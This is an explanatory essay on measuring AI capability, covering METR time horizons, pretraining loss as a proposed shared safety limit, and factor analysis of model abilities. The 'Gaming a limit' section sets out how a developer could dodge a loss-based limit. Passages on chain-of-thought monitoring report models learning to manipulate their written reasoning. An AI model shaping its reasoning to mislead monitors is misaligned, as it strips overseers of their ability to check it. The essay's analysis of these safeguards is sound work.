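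Part of that gap may come from impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to the comparison. If a quarter of the jobs that employees hand over can't be done as described, even a perfect system would succeed on only 75%, so it would have no 80% horizon. But METR's own work also suggests a gap. AI agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, and their results dropped substantially in later work when METR judged them as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model therefore has a different horizon for each kind of work, and METR's well-known chart shows one of the longer ones.

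### Are equal multiples equal steps?

Every doubling of human working time has the same height on METR's logarithmic chart. Nguyen and Fithian used 26 AI models and all 228 tasks to test whether every doubling is also equally hard for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian compared this line with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates in different places. They fitted both to some groups of tasks and used them to predict results on the rest. The curve did better on all 12 of their scoring measures, although the improvement came largely from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes.

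The curve is close to straight over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that stretch are about equally hard for AI, however long they take people. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart. Several models from the time of GPT-4 have horizons in the flat stretch, so some of the apparent progress in those years required little improvement in ability.

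Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each AI model an ability score that isn't tied to hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own improved method do, probably because METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch. METR's chart may therefore mostly show a latent ability, much as Epoch's index does, with hours as an approximate label on the axis. That would support the trend but make the chart less useful for judging what a model can do with a 15-minute task.

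Nguyen and Fithian's curve stops at about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks they analysed. They see no reason for it to stay straight beyond that. If it were flat between a week and a month, a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from a week to a month, which would look like an explosion on the chart. If it were steep there, horizons could stall while ability kept growing steadily.

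### Errors in the human times

METR's analysis treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in these times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less stable. If every human time were too high or too low by as much as individual people's times differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could really be seven hours or 37.

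METR's average of human working times leaves out failed attempts, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A task that one engineer finishes in three hours and three others give up on is harder than its three-hour time suggests.

If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the trend's doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out.

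Suppose ordinary engineers timed the one-hour tasks, while engineers twice as fast timed the 16-hour ones. The long tasks would take ordinary engineers 32 hours. A model whose horizon rose from the first group to the second would have doubled its horizon five times instead of four, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 2.9 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

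### Long tasks and hard tasks

Longer tasks tend to need more expertise, so length and difficulty are confounded. A model might fail at a long task because there are more steps to get wrong, or because some of the steps are too hard for it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the first possibility. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

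The flat stretch is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. If a 30-minute task were equivalent to 15 two-minute tasks in a row, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would finish it only 21% of the time. Yet Nguyen and Fithian found tasks of the two lengths about equally difficult. In that range, at least, difficulty depended more on what a task required than on how long it took.

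METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because people could easily share out the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. This way of counting is sensible, but it means that the relation between hours and difficulty partly reflects METR's choice of tasks, and other choices can break it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* mentions simple spatial reasoning, where AI does worse than the human time would suggest, and tasks that AI does quickly but that would take people extremely long. Nguyen and Fithian point to a METR study of video understanding and a separate study of a broad range of paid work, both of which found that human time predicted AI success poorly.

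For much stronger systems, the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If accumulated errors hold models back, a model that gets better at noticing and fixing its mistakes could go from week-long to year-long projects without any new expertise. If a lack of expertise holds them back, a year-long research project may require abilities that no week-long task does. The past trend can't show which explanation is right, because the longer tasks also required more expertise. Separating the two would take long tasks that need little expertise and short ones that only specialists can do.

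### Timing a year of work

The table shows what would happen if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026. The last column assumes 50 tasks at each length, four people attempting each task, and a 2,000-hour work year.

| Human time per task | Months until the best horizon gets there | Work needed to time 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 0 | 2.7 person-years |
| One work month (167 hours) | 9 | 17 person-years |
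| One work year (2,000 hours) | 22 | 200 person-years |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 34 | 2,000 person-years |

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend at that time, which was slower than today's, and expected AI to automate many software tasks that take humans a month within five years. At the current pace, the time horizon would reach a month in August 2027.

Money could pay for the person-years, but one person would still need a year to finish a year-long task, and the best horizon would grow tenfold in that time. To have year-long tasks ready when models reached that level, METR would have to start timing people when the best horizon was still about 200 hours. Existing baselines were already expensive. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, the human times in two of METR's task collections took several researcher-years to collect,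 and even those are incomplete.

Finding people to time may also become harder. In a follow-up to METR's trial of how AI affects programmers' speed, some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work. That trial had a different purpose, but people who won't do one task without AI are unlikely to work without it for a year. If METR let them use it, human times would shrink with every new model, and the same task would be rated as less difficult.

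Estimates are the obvious substitute for measured human times. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human completion times from the performance of AI models, so that each new benchmark doesn't need its own human study. Researchers can check these predictions where measured times exist. Beyond that range, the predictions would be AI difficulty converted into hours, using a relation between the two that might change for longer tasks. A "2,000-hour horizon" obtained this way would contain no new information about how long people take.

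Human working time is undefined for problems that nobody has solved, because an average of successful times needs at least one success. The Erdős problems in Epoch's benchmark were all open in August 2026, so the two that GPT-6 Astra solved had no human time. The hours that mathematicians had already spent on them without success can't substitute for one, because a human solution might have taken another week or another century. A time horizon in human hours therefore can't measure performance on these problems, which are where superhuman ability would appear.

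### METR's case for keeping the measure

METR's researchers know most of these objections and have published several of them. Their main argument for keeping the measure is that people understand it. Cotra calls it the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive, whereas few people could say what a rise from 150 to 160 on an index would mean for a programmer. Human time also allows comparisons between very different tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* treats the clear trend across such varied tasks as a sign that the measure captures something real.

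Other evidence also supports the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the horizons started from different levels. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports METR's doubling time, at least within the range of tasks that people have done.

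METR is more careful about what the numbers mean than many of its readers are. Its page explains why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople who post the chart on X to hint that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has called METR's benchmark the best available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Such extrapolation has the least support, because it depends on tasks far longer than any horizon METR has measured.

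Dropping human hours as the unit of difficulty would not solve the shortage of long tasks. Any benchmark for stronger models needs tasks that those models sometimes fail, and someone has to write them and work out how to score them. METR now reports an index alongside its time horizons. Reporting only the index would save the cost of timing people, but readers would have no way to relate the score to work they know.

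## Is text-prediction loss a yardstick that holds at any scale?

Testing text prediction avoids the shortage of tasks because every document can serve as a test. The model reads the opening and predicts what comes next, and we compare its prediction with the actual text. Nobody has to write problems or time people solving them. Developers run this test constantly while training language models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published years of previously private results and disagreed about how closely those results track capability.

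### Loss and perplexity

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through a vast collection of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score these predictions. We look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually followed, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average them. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the result is the cross-entropy loss:

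L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T.

Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 20% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.84. A lower loss means better prediction, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. Researchers calculate the loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that it can't score well by reproducing memorised text.

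Perplexity, e^L, is easier to picture than the loss L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as one choosing between two equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of about 2.1.

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for a symbol of probability p, so text to which a model assigns high probability takes up little space. A million tokens would compress to about 179 kilobytes with a model at a loss of 0.99, and to 137 kilobytes with one at 0.76. So as a measure of prediction, loss has a true zero and equal steps, like weight in kilograms.

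### The floor

No model can reach zero on real text, because some of it is unpredictable. A program might contain a randomly generated password, for instance. Researchers describe how loss approaches its lowest possible value with scaling laws. A common form, which a team at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other quantities by training many models of different sizes. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so the loss approaches its floor, E. If α is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the first term, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Equal reductions in loss therefore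 become harder to achieve as a model approaches the floor.

Past results are a poor guide to where the floor is. The table shows two invented curves. Each tenfold increase in computation removes 20% of the loss above a floor of 0.5 on the first curve, and 25% of the loss above a floor of 0.6 on the second.

| Training computation | Loss if the floor is 0.5 | Loss if the floor is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
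| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.820 | 0.825 |
| 10,000 | 0.705 | 0.727 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.631 | 0.671 |

A developer with results from only the first three rows could hardly tell the curves apart. Yet reaching a loss of 0.62 would take about 10,000 times as much computation on the second curve as on the first.

Equal drops in loss may also matter more near the floor. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but 55% if it is 0.65. The average also weights all tokens equally, while success at a task may depend on very few of them. Most tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated names. Suppose one token in a thousand determines whether the program works, and a new model raises the probability of the right one from 1% to 90%. This lowers the average loss by only 0.0045, even though the new model usually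 writes working programs where the old one almost always failed.

The floor in the formula also depends on the kind of model. A token that looks random to a model reading one page of code may be predictable to a model that can read the whole project. A new architecture could therefore reach a loss below the floor estimated from older models, and researchers would have to refit the scaling law.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

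In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for loss as a measure that all developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. On this view, progress in AI should follow progress in prediction. Publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

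KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) also summarises the argument that task-specific benchmarks quickly become outdated because models saturate them, whereas perplexity has remained the same measure for years and, in Pachocki's view, has reliably signalled new abilities. OpenAI calculated the losses below on a set of its internal source code.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
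|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

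Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would train past one limit, and on to the next, only once people could understand and monitor models well enough to meet a specified milestone. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other AI systems read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Eight days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

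An earlier essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), gives a good reason to base such limits on loss in particular. It observes that better pretraining was making models much smarter even when they did no reasoning in writing, and lists this among the reasons why OpenAI could rely less and less on reading their reasoning. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts without first writing out its thoughts, whereas a benchmark score usually mixes what a model can do silently with what it works out in writing. A developer whose main safeguard is reading the written reasoning most needs to track what the model can do silently.

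Loss also has an advantage over training computation, which some safety rules use as a threshold. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a reaction from Tenobrus, whom Mowshowitz lists as being from METR. Tenobrus pointed out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A limit on loss would count gains that a cap on computation would miss, because loss depends on the result of training and not on what went into it.

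Pachocki's sense of urgency comes from AI's progress in mathematics. According to KIberblick, as soon as OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, they saw solutions to long-open problems appear one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

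But the list of abilities in the table is a record of what OpenAI found after training each model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, responded that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki says much the same about the next stretch, where he does not know what to expect and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for it today. A scaling law can predict the loss of a model before anyone trains it, but nothing comparable converts that loss into a list of abilities. (Whether such abilities really appear at a threshold is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

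That weakens the case for any particular limit. Engineers can set a maximum load for a bridge because they know roughly where the steel will fail. Developers who set a limit of 0.70 would not know where the danger begins. They would have no evidence that 0.70 was safer than 0.69, or that 0.71 was safe at all. Such a limit can still be sensible, since regular stops give people time to examine what they have built.

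Researchers at several companies could improve on this by writing down now which abilities they expect at a loss of 0.70, and how likely each is. Testing the next models would then show whether anyone could predict abilities from loss. Wrong predictions would be useful too, because they would be a reason to take smaller steps between limits.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve along with a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

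Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports Kaplan's finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index and other tests, but hardly changed loss. Large-scale reinforcement learning is the stage of training that produced reasoning models.

OpenAI's models show how large the effect is. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but Epoch AI scored them at 129 and 143 on its index in September 2026. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which would suggest it is the stronger model, but it scored 138 to o3's 147. In both pairs, the 90% intervals for the scores are well apart. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, which included the arrival of reasoning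 models, the index rose by 27 points.

As a measure of capability, loss lacks the measurement invariance described in the first section. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge to tasks. Loss measures only the knowledge from pretraining, so a reasoning model and an older chatbot can have the same loss and very different abilities. We therefore need to know how a model was trained before we can interpret its loss.

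The same problem could get worse if AI systems stop learning mainly from text. A system that learned mostly by trial and error in simulated worlds might have a poor pretraining loss, or none at all, and still be very capable. Even among ordinary language models, lower perplexity does not guarantee a better model, as researchers at Google DeepMind showed in January 2026, according to KIberblick.

Pachocki accepts the main point. KIberblick lists several weaknesses that he admits, including that written reasoning greatly increases a model's capability without lowering its perplexity. He and Kaplan therefore disagree more about whether to base limits on loss than about what it measures. Pachocki's proposal also includes other measurements, so developers could stop when either the loss or a capability index reached its limit. This rule would have detected the progress of 2024 and 2025, but the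 index's problems at the top of its scale would also affect the rule.

Whether Kaplan is right to worry about a push towards reinforcement learning depends on how well people can monitor models' reasoning. If a limit stopped pretraining, developers would spend more on reinforcement learning, where many of the gains come through written reasoning that people can read. Those gains might be safer than the same gains from pretraining. But *An Alien Mind* warns that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that a model trained hard enough on very difficult goals can learn to adapt well-meaning thoughts to fit those goals. A limit on loss alone could then encourage training that makes written reasoning less trustworthy.

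### Gaming a limit

Developers have an incentive to raise their benchmark scores, but a limit on loss would give them an incentive to keep loss from falling while their models improved. They could leave text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teach the same skills afterwards. If the test were made of program code, they could pretrain on less code and more of everything else, then teach programming with reinforcement learning.

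A developer could also use a cruder method, such as blending the model's predictions with 10% random guessing, spread evenly over all tokens. This would multiply the probability of each correct token by at least 0.9, so the loss would rise by no more than 0.11, from 0.76 to almost 0.87. That is most of the way back to GPT-4's loss, yet the model would still rank every possible next token in the same order. An inspector with access to the model could spot and undo the trick, but not someone who received only the final number.

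A developer who avoided the limit through honest-looking choices of training data would be harder to catch, since companies change their data with every model anyway. An inspector would need to test the model on several kinds of text and compare the results with its abilities once all training is finished. The inspector would then be relying on capability tests, which the loss limit was meant to replace.

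### Why 0.76 at one company is not 0.76 at another

Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose a passage of 1,000 characters becomes 250 tokens under one company's system and 225 under another's. The first company's model has a loss of 0.76 per token, which adds up to 190 over the passage. If the second company's model predicts the whole passage equally well, its total is also 190, but its loss per token is 0.84. This difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it comes entirely from how the companies split the text.

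Dividing the total by the number of characters rather than tokens solves this problem. Both models in the example then score 0.19 per character. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company's published curve may not correct for this.

The choice of text is a harder problem. Code is usually more predictable than prose because it follows strict rules and repeats itself, and one company's code may be tidier than another's. Each company's models may also have seen earlier versions of its own code in training. OpenAI's figures come from its own code and Anthropic's from a different set of data, and METR warns that the two series can't be compared directly. Mowshowitz thinks this is acceptable at first because the change in loss within one family of models matters most. That would be enough for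 a company to set its own limit, but competitors would have no way to know whether they had all stopped at the same point.

The companies could relate their private test sets by running the same open models on each, much as Epoch uses two models to fix its scale. If two open models scored 1.00 and 0.90 on OpenAI's text and 1.30 and 1.10 on Anthropic's, a step of 0.1 at OpenAI would correspond to 0.2 at Anthropic. However, this relation would be reliable only up to the strength of the best open model, and the limits would apply to stronger models. A secret test set held by an outside body would be better, provided it stayed out of everyone's training data.

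### A break in one measure but not the others

OpenAI's figures also showed that loss had unexpectedly begun to fall faster. METR analysed them two days after publication in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text. METR fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. METR gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

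This speed-up, unlike those in the index, doesn't depend much on the choice of scale. If we convert the losses into perplexities, the later slope is still more than six times the earlier one. Measuring the distance to a floor would make the acceleration look larger, since the later models are closer to it. Under the scaling law, gains would also slow over time unless model size and data grew ever faster.

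The two slopes give different forecasts for Pachocki's window. A model at 0.76 would have a successor at 0.70 in less than five months at the recent pace, but in almost three years at the earlier one.

If lower loss brings more capability, a break this large should also appear in other measures. In a METR research note of 5 December, reported by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich write that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own shows a corresponding break. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index support this. OpenAI's best score rose from 147 with o3 in April 2025 to 156 with GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, or about 11 points a year. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, or about 17 points a year. A sevenfold acceleration would have taken OpenAI past 200 by then.

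Most of the earlier rise in the index came from reinforcement learning, though, not from lower loss, so there was no reason to expect a sevenfold acceleration. A fairer comparison uses a rough conversion from loss to index points. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, and Epoch scores GPT-4 about 13 points above the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023. At that rate, the recent fall in loss would by itself add 26 index points a year, more than the whole rise of 17. The index therefore does seem to have risen less than the fall in loss would predict.

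The exchange rate is very uncertain, however. Epoch's 90% intervals for those two old models are so wide that the gap between them could be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. If it were 3, the recent fall in loss would correspond to only 6 points a year. Adding the roughly 10 points a year that came from other sources before February gives almost exactly the rise that Epoch observed. That is an extreme reading of the intervals, and GPT-4 probably also gained from better later training, but it shows that the two measures may not conflict.

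### Three explanations

METR's note of 5 December suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as the thousands of tokens a reasoning model can write before it answers. Getting better at this raises benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. The indexes reflect both this ability and pretraining, because they let models use output flexibly. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from this ability in 2024 and 2025 and mostly from pretraining in 2026, with their overall scores rising fairly steadily. METR says its notes are less reviewed than its reports and don't necessarily represent the view of the whole organisation.

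This explanation requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time another sped up, a coincidence that would be less surprising if OpenAI moved researchers and computation from the first to the second. It would be easy to test by making each model answer with no written reasoning, or within a fixed number of tokens. If the explanation is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026. Pachocki's remark that better pretraining made models much smarter without written reasoning fits that prediction, but it is an impression from inside OpenAI, not a set of scores.

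Another explanation for why loss fell so fast, proposed in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that delayed gains from pretraining arrived together. It was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied those ideas using the much larger stock of computers it had built up in the meantime. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for a large training run of three to four months. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative must improve on.

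Epoch AI had independently found that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 and expected growth to resume with GPT-6, which fits this account. Anthropic's curve fits it too. In an update to its November note, METR says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the earlier years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic would have had less to catch up on because its progress had not stalled. If AI tools were accelerating pretraining research everywhere, we might expect a similar speedup at both companies. They could still account for part of the smaller change at Anthropic.

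The next models should help show whether 2026 was mainly a year of catching up. Over the four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, OpenAI's loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. If 2026 was mainly catch-up, loss should return to near that pace and be about 0.70 a year after that model. If the new pace continues, it will be about 0.60, unless the floor prevents it. gw's explanation does not by itself account for the lack of a break in the indexes, so both it and METR's could be true.

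The third possibility is that the break is an artefact of the test. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Mowshowitz doubts that a test artefact explains the shape of the curve. Chance alone is an unlikely cause. If the loss on individual tokens typically differed from the average by about 2, and the test contained only 10,000 independent tokens, the random error in a model's loss would be about 0.02. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 is more than seven times that. The error in the difference between models would be even smaller, because all the models predict the same text.

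A systematic error is more plausible. If later training data included part of the test text, newer models could have memorised it. A model would have to memorise about 16% of the text to produce the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76, but memorising less could still exaggerate the break. If AI models wrote some of the test code, newer models might also predict it better because they resemble the models that wrote it. The change of tokenizer is less likely to explain the break itself, because it came in 2024. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens for the same code, it would have raised the loss per token and hidden some progress during the flat years.

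OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing each model's loss per character on several kinds of text, including code that people wrote after the model's training ended. A real improvement in prediction would remain on new text, while an artefact would largely disappear. Raschka asks for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the points fell close to one smooth scaling curve, that would mean OpenAI's gains came mostly from more computation, while a drop below the old curve in 2026 would suggest better methods. Epoch AI warns, however, that training computation is hard to determine. For example, a developer might use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious how much of the larger model's computation to count.

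Release dates can mislead as well. If OpenAI began releasing models sooner after pretraining, loss would appear to fall faster even with no change in the research, so the chart would need to use the dates when pretraining ended. Only OpenAI has those dates and the base models. Outsiders can test METR's explanation without OpenAI's help by scoring any public model whose written reasoning they can switch off or cap.

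## Do the axes of ability stay the same as models change?

In 2026 OpenAI's loss improved much faster than the capability indexes, which suggests that predicting text and solving problems are at least partly separate abilities. Psychologists use factor analysis to find out how many separate abilities a set of tests measures. It summarises many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. Researchers have applied it to language models and found between one and eight abilities.

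### How factor analysis works

Suppose many models take six tests, three of vocabulary and three of arithmetic. Models that do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on the other two, and the same is true for arithmetic, but vocabulary scores correlate only weakly with arithmetic scores. Two numbers per model, one for vocabulary and one for arithmetic, would then capture most of the information in the six scores. Factor analysis uses these correlations to infer the abilities that could have produced them.

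With two factors, the equation for a model's score x on one test is

x = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + e.

Here f₁ and f₂ are the model's levels of the two abilities. The loadings λ₁ and λ₂ show how strongly the test depends on each ability, and e covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If two tests share a single ability, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations at once.

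The correlations still don't fully determine the factors. Adding factors never makes the fit worse, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. They can also rotate the axes without changing the fit, just as a city map works equally well whether its grid runs north to south or along the main street. Finally, the method gives only numbers, so researchers decide whether to call a factor "reasoning" by looking at which tests load on it.

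### One factor, three or eight

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They expected the tests to form four groups taken from research on human intelligence: reasoning with new problems, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. That structure gave impossible results, including negative variances, so they settled on a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading. In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

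Other studies found more factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) tested 29 models on 27 tasks and found three, labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which together explained 82% of the variance. The fit was poor, as expected with so few models, but a second statistical method produced much the same factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents and graduate-level reasoning.

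Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The analysis of 156 models compared the real scores with random data and kept only the factors that stood out from chance. Maimon and colleagues aimed to explain 85% of the variance and set a minimum size for each factor. A single factor that explains 75% would have fallen short, so their rule would have added at least one more. They don't regard eight as the one correct number of factors.

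One-factor and three-factor models can also describe the same data. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found were correlated with each other (comprehension and reasoning at 0.51, for example), so a general factor could sit above them, as it does in theories of human intelligence.

The axes also depend on which tests a study includes. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because their data included several tests of raw text prediction, which Ilić and Gignac's did not. Even when studies share a test, they can place it on different axes. In HellaSwag, for example, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short scene. Ilić and Gignac classified it as reasoning, but its scores correlated at 0.95 with a test of sentence comprehension and only 0.45 with one of mathematical reasoning. Burnell and colleagues initially labelled it as knowledge, but it fell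 on their comprehension factor. Maimon and colleagues found it on the same factor as tests of paraphrase and sentiment.

The mix of models in a study can also create a factor. Burnell and colleagues included some models that had gone through instruction tuning, which is later training that teaches a model to follow requests, and some that had not. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). We can't tell from the data whether tuning caused both differences, but the pattern resembles the later gap between loss and the indexes. All 60 models in the eight-factor study had gone through instruction tuning, so this contrast could not appear there.

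### Abilities that vanish from the map

The ADeLe Team, which has developed an alternative to factor analysis, thinks this dependence on the models makes factor analysis unsuitable for AI. Factor analysis explains differences between test-takers, so it can't find an ability that nearly every model in a generation has, or that none has. This matters little for people, because the structure of human abilities changes slowly, but new AI models arrive every few months.

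The table shows an invented example with two generations of four models. Each figure is the average score on several tests of the same ability.

| Model | Grammar | Arithmetic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old A | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Old B | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Old C | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Old D | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| New E | 100 | 70 | 20 |
| New F | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| New G | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| New H | 100 | 95 | 60 |

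A researcher who studied only the old models would find two unrelated abilities, grammar and arithmetic. Planning would be missing because every old model scores zero on it. A researcher who studied only the new models would find arithmetic and planning but not grammar, even though the new models are better at grammar than the old ones.

Combining the generations produces correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 between the three columns, and a single factor explains about two thirds of their variance, because the new models are better at everything. Within each generation, however, being good at one thing does not predict being good at another. A general factor in a varied collection of models may therefore mainly reflect the field's improvement in many areas at once, rather than a general ability.

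Checks on existing models can't rule out that the axes will change in future models. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of their models, the eight factors hardly changed. But the remaining models came from the same population, and the factors described newer models less well than older ones.

Language models can have only one to three abilities and still be "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. The ADeLe Team also considers these two claims inconsistent, but a factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model were excellent at programming and very bad at remembering last week's conversation, they would share a very uneven profile, and one factor might still explain almost all the differences between them.

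A very different system could fail to fit the existing axes. It might have an ability that no earlier model had and that no existing axis covers. Or it might lack an ability, such as fluent grammar, that every earlier model had and that researchers had stopped testing.

### Is the general factor just size?

Scores on different benchmarks might correlate because larger models tend to do better on all of them, just as primary school children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to have more general ability (a correlation of 0.54), although the gains were steepest among small models.

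Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from ability. The study used results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of multiple-choice task, such as spotting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Model size alone accounted for almost half of the differences between models on this factor.

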